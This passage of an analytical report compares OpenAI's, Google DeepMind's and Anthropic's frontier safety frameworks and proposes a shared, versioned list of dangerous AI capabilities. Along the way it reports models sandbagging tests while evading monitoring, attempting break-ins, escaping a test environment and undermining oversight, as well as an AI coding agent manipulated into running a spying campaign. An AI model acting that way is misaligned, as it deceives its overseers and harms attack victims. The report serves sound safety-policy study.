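Manipulation then reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May to show how the company meets new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the "foundation" of OpenAI's approach. The new framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks, alongside cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. Manipulation is the only one without numbered tiers, and OpenAI repeats that monitoring after release may work better than tests before it.

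OpenAI therefore has two current lists with different contents, and only one of them covers manipulation. The first defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the second, severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The top cyber level has almost the same wording in both, but it is called "Critical" in the first and "Tier 3" in the second.

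### Google DeepMind's tracked levels

Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). By version 3.0, biosecurity had been broadened to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and autonomy was no longer a separate domain. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also had a separate, exploratory section on misalignment, meaning models that might work against the people in charge of them.

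In version 3.1, Google DeepMind merged misalignment with machine-learning research and added "tracked capability levels", which sit below the critical ones. There are two so far. The first covers help with CBRN attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. The second covers stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to use what it can discover about its own situation. A model reaches this level if Google DeepMind cannot rule out that the model, without further safeguards, would significantly undermine human control.

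In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomed the lower levels because they prompt a company to act before a risk becomes severe, but found them badly defined. The two CBRN levels differ only in whether the harm is significant or severe, and Google DeepMind doesn't explain the distinction. It is also unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth level, arguably the most important of the new ones. The reviewer could only guess why Google DeepMind had merged misalignment and machine-learning research: "presumably because the two risks have similar threat models".

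The new name is also confusing because OpenAI uses "tracked" for the capabilities with its strictest rules, while Google DeepMind uses it for the levels with milder ones. The companies also use "critical" differently. Google DeepMind's critical level for CBRN concerns help for people with low to medium resources, which is closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. A journalist could accurately report that one company's model was "critical" for biology and another's was not, and readers would probably get the comparison backwards.

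One of Google DeepMind's levels for AI research describes an outcome rather than a capability. A model reaches it when people have used the model to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated substantially as a result, so testers can confirm it only after it has happened. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has a similar clause, but OpenAI labels it a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the superhuman research agent. An entry on a public list would need both kinds of indicator.

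### Anthropic changes what a threshold does

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest of the three frameworks. Version 1.0, from September 2023, sorted whole models into "AI Safety Levels", modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. A model reached the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomous abilities.

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic wrote separate thresholds for CBRN weapons and AI research. It also reduced autonomous replication to a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing but doesn't by itself require stronger safeguards. OpenAI did much the same six months later when it made replication a Research Category. Version 2.1, from March 2025, added a second CBRN threshold and split the AI research threshold in two. The lower one was the ability to do an entry-level Anthropic researcher's job, and the higher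 one was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

Anthropic made a more basic change in version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026. Until then, it had committed to holding back a model that crossed a threshold until the required safeguards were ready. The new version separates the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to adopt the second set on its own.

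Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was that its tests had often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, which is another argument for letting testers record "cannot rule out". The second was that no company could achieve the strongest safeguards alone, such as protection against theft by the most capable states. This second reason concerns what a company should do about a capability, so it is no reason to define the capability differently.

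Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports on its models. The GovAI reviewer recommended that Google DeepMind do something similar, and noted that Anthropic has said it will seek outside review of the reports under certain conditions.

The table compares the three developers across several versions. "Yes" means that the capability had a threshold with consequences attached.

| Capability | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Google DeepMind, 1.0 (2024) | Google DeepMind, 3.0 (2025) | Google DeepMind, 3.1 (2026) | Anthropic, 2.1 (2025) |
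|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, plus a lower level | Yes, two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Research only | No | Yes, within CBRN | Yes, within CBRN | Yes, within CBRN |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under study |
| AI research | Yes, within autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, two thresholds |
| Autonomy and replication | Yes | Research only | Yes | No separate domain | No separate domain | Checkpoint only |
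| Persuasion or manipulation | Yes | Removed | No | Added | Yes, exploratory | No |
| Evading oversight | Deception tests only | Research only | No | Exploratory | Lower level only | No separate threshold |

Biological weapons and AI research are the only rows with a threshold in every version. All three companies gave autonomy and replication less prominence over time, even as their models became much better at acting alone.

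### Astra reaches the top level

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework said that if a model had Critical cyber capability, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

After the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. On 18 August it said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, was still on hold and that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of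 the old framework dated from 2023.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed there. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a version 3.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI said that the new security work had been very costly and had delayed its research. It estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

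It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule. By the time it made the designation, it had put new security requirements in place for large training runs, so it can argue that it had met the condition for continuing. But smaller-scale work on Astra had continued under stricter controls through much of August, and the halt rule doesn't mention models that only might be Critical. The framework had also never described a Critical standard, and its appendix on safeguards covers only the High level. OpenAI was therefore writing the standard while deciding whether it had met it, and outsiders had no previously published standard to compare the result with.

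The case for releasing Astra rested on several layers of protection. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's training to refuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted models to break into nearby systems instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. These figures are useful, but the framework contains no number to compare them with, so a reader can't tell whether 91.5% passed easily or barely.

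The designation also depends on the version. In 2023, one route to the Critical level required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". Version 2 requires the same ability in many hardened, real-world critical systems. The second route, planning and carrying out new kinds of attack against hardened targets, stayed the same. The newer wording is more practical because OpenAI had good evidence for it, while evidence about all software would have been nearly impossible to collect. It also widened the entry, so a model previously found to be below Critical might not be below it now.

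There is also some doubt about who maintains the document. OpenAI gave the job to its Preparedness team in 2023. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

### What a public list would have changed

Suppose that a public list had existed in April 2025, under rules like those proposed above, with persuasion as entry DC-0031 (another made-up number). OpenAI could still have stopped testing for persuasion, since the list's panel would have no power over a company's own framework. But removing the entry would have taken seven of the panel's nine votes, so OpenAI could only have asked the panel to remove it. OpenAI's reasons would then have appeared alongside any dissent, perhaps from someone who shared Bogen's worry. The panel could also have marked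 the entry "no accepted test", to acknowledge OpenAI's best argument without implying that the capability had gone away.

Google DeepMind would then have filed its manipulation level in September as overlapping with DC-0031. The entry would now show that OpenAI tracked persuasion from 2023 to 2025 and listed manipulation again in 2026 without tiers, that Google DeepMind adopted an exploratory level, and that Anthropic judged the subject too poorly understood to include. At present, finding this out means spending an afternoon reading half a dozen documents.

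A requirement to give reasons would have mattered more for the obscure removals than for the well-known ones. OpenAI explained what it did with persuasion, nuclear weapons and autonomy. It didn't explain why it stopped counting help for experts with weaker new pathogens, or say what happened to the deception tests. The versioning rules in the previous section would have required the list's editors to record both changes and the reasons for them.

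Stable identifiers would have helped most with comparisons over time. Readers of a 2024 scorecard that rates a model "medium" for model autonomy can't tell whether OpenAI was rating its research skills or its ability to acquire resources, because the definition of medium includes both coding tasks and renting servers. Giving each capability its own identifier from the start would have kept those results usable after OpenAI split the category.

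The list would have made little difference in the Astra case. OpenAI published its doubts within a day and its conclusion within a month, and a shared definition of "hardened" would only have made the conclusion easier to check. A standard for safeguards was missing, and a list of capabilities doesn't supply one.

### The developers' case for keeping control

The developers have good reasons to write these documents themselves. A threshold in a framework can stop an expensive training run, so a company will reasonably want to choose how that threshold is worded. Requiring outside approval could also cause delays. If OpenAI had needed an outside panel's approval before saying that it could not rule out Critical capability, the announcement would probably have come weeks later.

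Some thresholds are also specific to one company. OpenAI defines its High threshold for self-improvement relative to its own researchers' output in 2024, and Google DeepMind's automation level refers to teams of researchers at Google. An outside editor could write a general definition of automated AI research but would lack the internal records needed to apply it.

Separate frameworks also let developers experiment. Google DeepMind could try a level for manipulation, label it exploratory and drop it later if it proved useless. A panel that needs seven votes to remove an entry would be slower to admit a mistake. And if outsiders controlled the text, companies might publish as little as possible. Adler pointed out in 2025 that nothing strictly required OpenAI to update its framework, though newer laws have weakened that argument.

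The companies' conflict of interest still counts against this. Version 2 lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided OpenAI says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. Critics who spoke to Goldman and Kahn saw this as the start of a race to the bottom. The conditions make the clause more defensible than the critics suggest, but a competitor's release can only be a reason to change the safeguards, because it doesn't affect whether a model can find flaws in a browser.

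Most of the developers' arguments are about how to respond to a capability: when to pause, what to protect and whom to give access. They are much weaker reasons for each company to have its own names and definitions. OpenAI could write the next version of its list around shared entries, attach its own safeguards to "DC-0017, Level 3", and still decide for itself when to stop training.

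## How often to update

If a developer built its framework around shared entries, its testers would need to know when those entries might change. Weekly changes would make the list hard to test against, but if it were updated only every four years, it could still describe models from 2022.

### Release dates

The existing lists have very different schedules.

| List | Releases | Time between releases |
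|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | 22 April and 28 October 2025, 28 April and 13 October 2026 | 168 to 191 days since October 2020, 181 on average |
| CWE | 3 April 2025 (4.17), 30 April 2026 (4.20), 28 October 2026 (5.0), with 4.18 and 4.19 in between | 143 days on average, leaving out fixes and parallel versions |
| ATLAS | 18 updates from June 2021 to October 2025, monthly by May 2026 | 1 to 7 months, 3.1 on average, now 1 |
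| OWASP, web | 2003, 2004, 2007, 2010, 2013, 2017, 2021, 2025 | 1, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 years |
| OWASP, language models | May 2023 (0.5), October 2023 (1.1), 17 November 2024, 3 August 2026 | 5, 13 and 20.5 months |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | August 2024, December 2024, April 2025, December 2025 | 4, 4 and 8 months, with apparently nothing since |

ATT&CK has the steadiest release schedule, going by the dates in MITRE's *Version History*. Between major versions, MITRE also makes point releases, mainly to correct typos and data. According to MITRE's *Website Changelog*, version 17.1 came out 14 days after 17.0, and 18.1 came out 16 days after 18.0. Point releases rarely contain new content, so users usually have to wait for the next major version to get new techniques.

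Even a full release may add few or no new entries. MITRE counted 943 weaknesses in CWE in April 2025 and 944 a year later. In the April 2026 release, MITRE added no weaknesses but made major changes to 128 entries. Much of that work went into real examples, detection methods and advice on fixing the flaws.

OWASP aims to revise its web list every three to four years, according to the technology company Kapernikov. It took comments on the 2025 edition until 20 November 2025, and Reflectiz's *OWASP Top Ten 2025* dates the confirmed version to January 2026. OWASP updates its language-model list more often, but AI agents became common between the last two editions. It responded by publishing a separate Top 10 for agents in December 2025, as Real Python notes.

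### Four delays

Before anyone tests for a new capability under its own entry, someone has to notice it, the maintainers have to accept and release an entry for it, and users have to adopt that release.

Nobody can say exactly when a capability first appears, because a model may spend months inside a company before its release. The delay between release and independent testing is easier to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* dates each measurement. METR published a result for GPT-5 in August 2025, the month the model came out. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December, and METR published results for both in early February 2026. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models altogether. METR already knew how to measure what it was testing in these cases, and a capability that nobody was testing for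 could easily go unnoticed for longer.

Acceptance can be slower. In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted a spying operation by state-sponsored attackers, who had manipulated its coding agent into trying to break into targets around the world with little human involvement. Seven months later, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reported that ATT&CK still had no technique for AI that runs the steps of an attack and decides what to do next. MITRE added AI-enabled techniques to ATT&CK in October 2026. If they cover this behaviour, acceptance and release together took eleven months. CWE-1427, the weakness behind prompt injection, took five months from submission to publication.

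If entries become ready at random times and releases are regular, the average wait for a release is half the interval, which is three months for ATT&CK and two weeks for a monthly list. Irregular releases make the wait longer, because an entry is more likely to become ready during a long gap than during a short one. The ATLAS updates that MITRE lists from 2021 to 2025 were 3.1 months apart on average, but the average wait would be 2.1 months, which is more than half the average gap. This is the sum of the squared gaps divided by twice their total, or 216 / (2 × 52).

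The speed of adoption varies most. Tidal Cyber (2026), a security company whose product relies heavily on ATT&CK, announced support for version 19 just 15 days after its release. Cortex XDR, a detection product from Palo Alto Networks, is at the other extreme. In *Cortex XDR MITRE ATT&CK v16*, a post on the company's user forum, a customer reports that the product's menus still seemed to match version 16, from October 2024, after version 19 had come out. By then version 17 was more than a year old. The customer was already receiving reports from Palo Alto's own research team that used version 19, and had to file new attacks under an old heading or leave the field blank. This is one user's account, based partly on a support reply from some months earlier, but the mismatch is specific enough to be credible.

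Users may still have work to do after a product changes. Elastic automatically updates the rules it supplies, but customers have to remap the ones they wrote themselves. Downloads are therefore a poor measure of adoption. OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of its 2026 language-model list within 48 hours, which shows interest in the list but doesn't show whether people's tools had changed.

| Delay | Short example | Long example |
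|---|---|---|
| Appearance to notice | Within a month of public release (GPT-5) | Two to three months after release (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Notice to acceptance | Under five months (CWE-1427) | At least seven months (AI-run attacks in ATT&CK) |
| Acceptance to release | Two weeks on average (monthly releases) | Ten months on average (OWASP's language-model list) |
| Release to adoption | 15 days (Tidal Cyber) | More than a year (Cortex XDR) |

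A fast case would take roughly half a year, based on CWE-1427's five months, which include the wait for release, plus 15 days for adoption. A slow case would take about two years, with two and a half months for notice, seven for acceptance, three for release (ATT&CK's average) and twelve for adoption. Both totals are plausible, but they combine figures from different lists, so neither describes an actual entry.

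### How much models improve in the meantime

If a capability doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during a delay of L months before the entry takes effect. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives METR's latest published doubling times, which are for time horizons, here the length of task that a model completes about half the time.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in two years |
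|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196.5 days | 1.9 times | 13 times |
| 2023 onwards | 130.8 days | 2.6 times | 48 times |
| 2024 onwards | 88.6 days | 4.2 times | 302 times |

The middle row is probably the best guide, because it leaves out the oldest models but uses more data than the last row. METR's range for that row is 107 to 161 days, which implies growth of 2.2 to 3.3 times in six months and 23 to 113 times in two years.

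METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could manage tasks of 320 minutes. If a list's editors wrote an entry's levels with that model in mind and then waited six months to update them, the best models would by then manage 14-hour tasks. After two years, they would manage 255-hour tasks, which is more than six working weeks, and the levels would describe a kind of model that hardly anyone still used.

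One early check suggests this isn't too fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster's review of past predictions, cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The formula predicts only eight hours. But the estimates were very noisy by then, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models.

The calculation assumes a constant doubling time. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes the same data and gets a similar doubling time of about 4.3 months, but argues that the data fit more than one growth curve. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds a doubling time of 4.8 months and is better corroboration because it uses different tasks. Both rely on models from early 2026 or before. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so it is hard to check whether the trend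 has continued since.

The calculation also assumes that a dangerous capability grows as fast as the ability to do METR's tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. That assumption is reasonable for finding software flaws but much more doubtful for helping a novice through laboratory work, where the novice's manual skill may be the limit. And a model that can do tasks 48 times as long isn't 48 times as dangerous, since it may have crossed several thresholds or none.

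Fast growth in AI capabilities makes the list's levels and evidence go out of date sooner than its definitions. The definition of DC-0017, finding unknown flaws in software, would apply equally well to models from 2026 and 2028. OWASP's categories for language models have also changed much less than their rankings.

### The case against speed

When a test changes, many old results may not be updated to match. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR increased its tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some were too far behind the frontier to be worth re-estimating.

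The same models also scored quite differently on the new tasks. The score for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks are better, and they probably are, but comparing one model's old score with another's new score would mix the effect of changing the test with actual progress.

Retesting also takes time. If an institute follows ten models and needs a week to test each, the bottom of METR's range, retesting them all after each half-yearly release would take 20 weeks a year. Monthly releases would require 120 weeks of testing a year, so the institute would have to run several tests at once.

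Frequent changes would be hard on everyone else too. If there were a breaking change every month, each with about eight weeks' notice (the notice given for CWE 5.0), users would always be preparing for two at once. Many would stop updating, and the adoption delay would grow.

Editors also write worse definitions in a hurry. If they publish an entry a week after a striking incident, they may define the capability too closely around that incident and have to split the entry later. A slower schedule gives specialists time to find cases that the wording doesn't fit.

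### Choosing a schedule

Fixed release dates help users plan. A laboratory can finish a round of tests under one version, and a software company can reserve staff for the next. But an entry that just misses one ATT&CK release has to wait about six months for another.

Continuous release removes the wait between versions, but a definition could change between the first test run and the report, since a METR evaluation takes at least a week or two. Two laboratories working in the same month might also use different definitions without realising it. Continuous release therefore suits adding incidents to an entry's history, but not changing the entry's definition.

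New models create the need for updates, but they launch too often for each one to prompt a new version of the list. Between 3 February and 8 May 2026, METR added seven models to its page and named three more recent ones that it had not measured. A list that followed every launch would have needed a new version at least every two weeks. Developers would also set the timetable, and a company could launch a model before the panel had time to consider an awkward entry. A major launch should instead lead to tests against the current list, and to a proposal for a new entry if testers find something that doesn't fit.

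The remaining option is to keep fixed releases and publish provisional entries between them. MITRE does something similar with ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) announced a report on incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act without continuous human oversight. MITRE mapped the incidents to ATLAS techniques and looked for steps that attackers depended on. Cunningham and Dotter describe a "rapid response" process for such reports, which lets MITRE publish an analysis before deciding on every change to the list.

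Some provisional entries will turn out to be wrong, and people may cite them anyway. But a provisional entry with a permanent number at least gives testers a shared place to file early results. If the panel rejects the entry, its number and the reasons for the rejection stay on record.

This last option is best for a capability list, provided that different parts of an entry change at different speeds. MITRE's *Versioning Philosophy* makes a similar division for ATT&CK. The underlying data standard changes over years, ATT&CK's own format over months to years, and the content of individual entries every few weeks or months.

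| Part of the list | When it changes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, scope limits and evidence requirements | Twice a year, in May and November | Eight weeks' notice and a crosswalk |
| Levels | At the same two releases | Editors may add a level but never redefine an existing one |
| Test results, incidents and newly accepted tests | Monthly | Each result keeps the versions of the entry and the test |
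| Provisional entries | In the next monthly update after the editors accept a proposal for review | The panel votes before the next half-yearly release, or the one after if the proposal arrives late |
| Factual errors | As soon as the editors confirm them | The entry's history records the correction |

May and November fall shortly after ATT&CK's usual releases, so the editors could promptly update the links from cyber entries. An entry that passes the vote would keep its provisional label for two half-yearly releases. Monthly evidence updates could have recorded OpenAI's doubts about Astra in August 2026 and its conclusion in September, while half-yearly updates alone would probably have shown only the conclusion.

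When a test becomes too easy, the editors should ask laboratories to run the old and new versions on the same few models before they drop the old one. METR did this for two older models just before their developers withdrew them. At least some of these models should have weights that anyone can download, since no company can withdraw those.

Under this schedule, it might take a month to notice a capability, another month to add it as a provisional entry, two weeks on average until the next monthly update, and three months for that update to reach users' tools. The three months are a target, based on the Cortex customer's request that Palo Alto commit to updates within 90 days. The total is five and a half months, during which a capability on METR's post-2023 trend would grow by a factor of about 2.4.

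Adoption takes more than half of that time, and the host can't control it. But the host could publish a table showing which version each laboratory and testing product uses. The Cortex customer had looked for that information about a single product and couldn't find it without asking support.

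## Finding the capabilities that are missing

A fast revision schedule helps only after somebody notices that an entry is missing. That can take a long time, because people filing a result can nearly always find an existing entry that fits well enough.

The clearest example comes from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared what the account holders had used Claude for with the then-current version 18 of ATT&CK. All 13,873 recorded actions fitted existing entries, and together they covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. But ATT&CK had no identifier for the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous actor.

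The group behind the spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let the agent carry out successive stages of an attack and choose what to do next. The group used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16. Several low-risk actors used more than 30, so counting techniques would not have singled it out.

### Forced mapping

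Forced mapping means filing a new behaviour under an old entry that doesn't capture what is new about it. MITRE did this when it filed the same campaign under ordinary techniques, such as Account Discovery and Active Scanning, in *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, a record from version 19 of ATT&CK. These labels are correct, since the agent did look for accounts and scan for targets. An analyst can learn from the campaign's name and the comments that an AI was running it, but a program that counts techniques will treat it like any campaign run by people.

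The perfect fit in Anthropic's study could also be a result of its method. The company summarised each account's activity, extracted the tactics, techniques and procedures from the summary, and mapped those to ATT&CK. Someone looking for techniques in a summary will find them, but could easily leave out a behaviour that matches no known technique before the counting starts. Among almost 14,000 actions, a few would normally be hard to classify, so editors who see no such cases should check how people did the classification.

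Anthropic identified the group as the most dangerous by using its own risk score, on which the group received 100 out of 100. Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the score, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation (0.27 squared).

Anthropic calculates the score by adding components for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. If it multiplied them instead, someone who had built working malware but had no known victim could score zero. Adding them makes sense for deciding whom to investigate, but the score measures how concerned Anthropic is about a case, and Anthropic warns that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

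The company also designed the score after it had investigated the spying campaign, so the campaign's score of 100 isn't independent evidence that it was the most dangerous. Guru and colleagues checked whether the results depended on their ratings of technical skill, and found that the top six actors stayed in the same order without them. That check is useful, but the remaining components also depend on Anthropic's judgement. The argument for a new entry holds regardless of the score, because an AI agent ran most of an intrusion into government and infrastructure targets, and nobody could record this with an ATT&CK identifier.

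### What MITRE has added since

MITRE has added several entries about AI to ATT&CK since version 18. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*, the April 2026 release included Query Public AI Services, which covers attackers' use of AI for research and planning, and Generate Content, which covers their use of it to produce text or audio-visual material.

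Version 20 followed in October. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide by Rees, marks nine additions, including direct and indirect prompt injection, the technique Anti-Automation Evasion with two sub-techniques, and one new sub-technique each under Stage Capabilities and Disable or Modify Tools. A Japanese trade article by 三村 (2026), *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, also mentions data theft through AI agents and the theft of app-specific passwords. None of these nine additions appears to cover an AI that runs an attack.

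ATT&CK now has entries for attacking an AI, asking it questions and having it write things, but more than a year after the spying campaign it apparently still has none for putting an AI in charge of an attack. Anthropic said in June that it was discussing such behaviour with MITRE, so MITRE may still add an entry.

Some people would doubt that any capabilities are missing. Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary, in a talk listed in MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, argued that attackers have mostly used the same small set of techniques for years. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes research from around the August Black Hat conference in which AI made attacks faster and larger without replacing the old methods. The most common techniques in Anthropic's data also hardly changed during the year. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA shares advice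 for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* that America's cyber agency, in its December advice on AI-driven attacks, said many of its long-standing best practices remained critical.

This is a good argument for keeping the existing techniques, since a company has to change a stolen password whether the thief was a person or a program. It is weaker when applied to a list of AI capabilities, because someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it can run a whole attack, and they can't learn that from a record of the separate steps. Two weeks before the American advice, Google warned that agentic frameworks, software that lets a model act by itself, were bringing the hacking threat to an "inflection point" (Geller, *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns*).

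Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing ones. These would be awkward to add to a matrix arranged by tactic, because a category like orchestration belongs in every column. They are easier to add to a capability list that already has one entry for planning and another, such as the made-up DC-0040, for a whole attack chain.

### An early list, three and a half years later

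One way to estimate how much a list is likely to miss is to compare an old list with what happened next. In May 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading public model, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) named nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for.

The evidence is strongest for cyber-offence. Besides the spying campaign and the Hugging Face intrusion, hackers used an AI system to guide attacks in Mexico. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) classifies the case as an incident because the attackers stole government data, although they failed to reach the systems that control physical equipment. In October, a cheaper model joined Astra at OpenAI's Critical threshold, as Pogorelec reports in *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

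On AI development, Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had found a way to cut the training time of Gemini, the model behind the agent, by 1%. The saving is small, but the capability is the one Shevlane and colleagues described. On situational awareness, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

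| Capability named in 2023 | Evidence by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Real intrusions; two OpenAI models at the Critical threshold | Hit |
| Deception | Astra could underperform on tests without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring | Hit, in testing |
| Long-horizon planning | METR's estimated time horizons reached about 12 hours with Opus 4.6 | Hit |
| AI development | AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini | Hit |
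| Situational awareness | Models could often recognise a test | Hit |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories; no clear case of severe harm | Partial |
| Weapons acquisition | Help with writing virology protocols; no significant effect in a laboratory trial of mid-2025 models | Partial |
| Self-proliferation | OpenAI's models broke out of a test and moved between systems; no well-documented case of a model keeping itself running | Partial |
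| Political strategy | No clear case | None yet |

Five hits, three partial hits and one capability without a clear case is a good record for a list from 2023. Under cyber-offence, Shevlane and colleagues even included the behaviour that ATT&CK lacked, which is making effective decisions after getting into a network. Together with long-horizon planning, that describes the spying campaign well, two and a half years before it happened. They could anticipate it because they considered what a model might become able to do, whereas MITRE records what intruders have done.

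This record makes the list's predictions look somewhat better than they were, though. "Cyber-offence" is so broad that almost any AI-assisted break-in would have counted as a hit. People at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also helped write the list, and those companies then tested for many of the capabilities on it, which made evidence of those capabilities more likely to turn up. A dangerous capability that nobody thought to test for would be missing from the table above and wouldn't be counted as a miss.

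The list by Shevlane and colleagues had no entry for what groups of AI systems can do together, such as dividing up a task so that no single system looks suspicious. It also left out the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. It is unfair to count that second omission as a fault, because flattery is a propensity and the list was of capabilities that could contribute to extreme harm.

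### A hard case: new attacks on cryptography

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published cryptography results that an unreleased Claude model had found. One was a new way for a quantum computer to attack certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some of the newest encryption relies on lattice problems being too hard to solve. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack doesn't break current American standards, but the panel expects the attack to improve.

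Hardly any of the lists had a good place for this.

| List | Nearest entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | Cyber-offence, which covers finding vulnerabilities in hardware, software and data | Loose |
| The twelve developer frameworks in METR's comparison | Cyberattacks | Loose; none of the headings mentions cryptography |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Exploits for hardened systems, or new attacks on hardened targets | Poor; a mathematical result is neither |
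| ATT&CK | Weaken Encryption, in which an intruder interferes with the encryption on a victim's device | Poor |
| EU Code of Practice | Offensive cyber capabilities | Loose |
| Irregular's taxonomy | Breaking encryption methods such as AES or RSA | Good |

Irregular's entry names two older methods, but the idea is the same, so the discovery did fit an entry on one list. That entry appears only among the list's "strengths", though, which people wouldn't use to plan tests.

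The draft entry DC-0017 would not have covered it either, because its scope is flaws in source code and compiled programs, and a lattice attack would work against a program that contained no mistakes. A tester in a hurry might still file the result there, since "finds unknown flaws" seems to fit. That would mislead an overseer about the response needed. Browser maintainers can often repair a flaw in days, but governments and banks take years to replace an encryption method, and an enemy may already have stored the encrypted data to read later. A separate entry for finding attacks on cryptographic methods would make this difference clear. Testing the capability also requires different experts, and the evidence can be unusually good because a computer can check a proof.

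Writing the codebreaking entry required no special foresight, since codebreaking is an old part of spying and models were already proving new theorems. A more likely reason for the omission is that the people who write cyber thresholds mostly come from network security, where attackers usually bypass encryption because breaking it is too hard.

### Estimating what nobody has listed

Comparing many lists can show how incomplete each one is. For the first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks from 43 frameworks into 23 subdomains and counted how many subdomains each framework mentioned. On average, a framework covered 34% of them, or about eight. Nearly a quarter of the frameworks covered less than 20%, and the most complete covered 70%.

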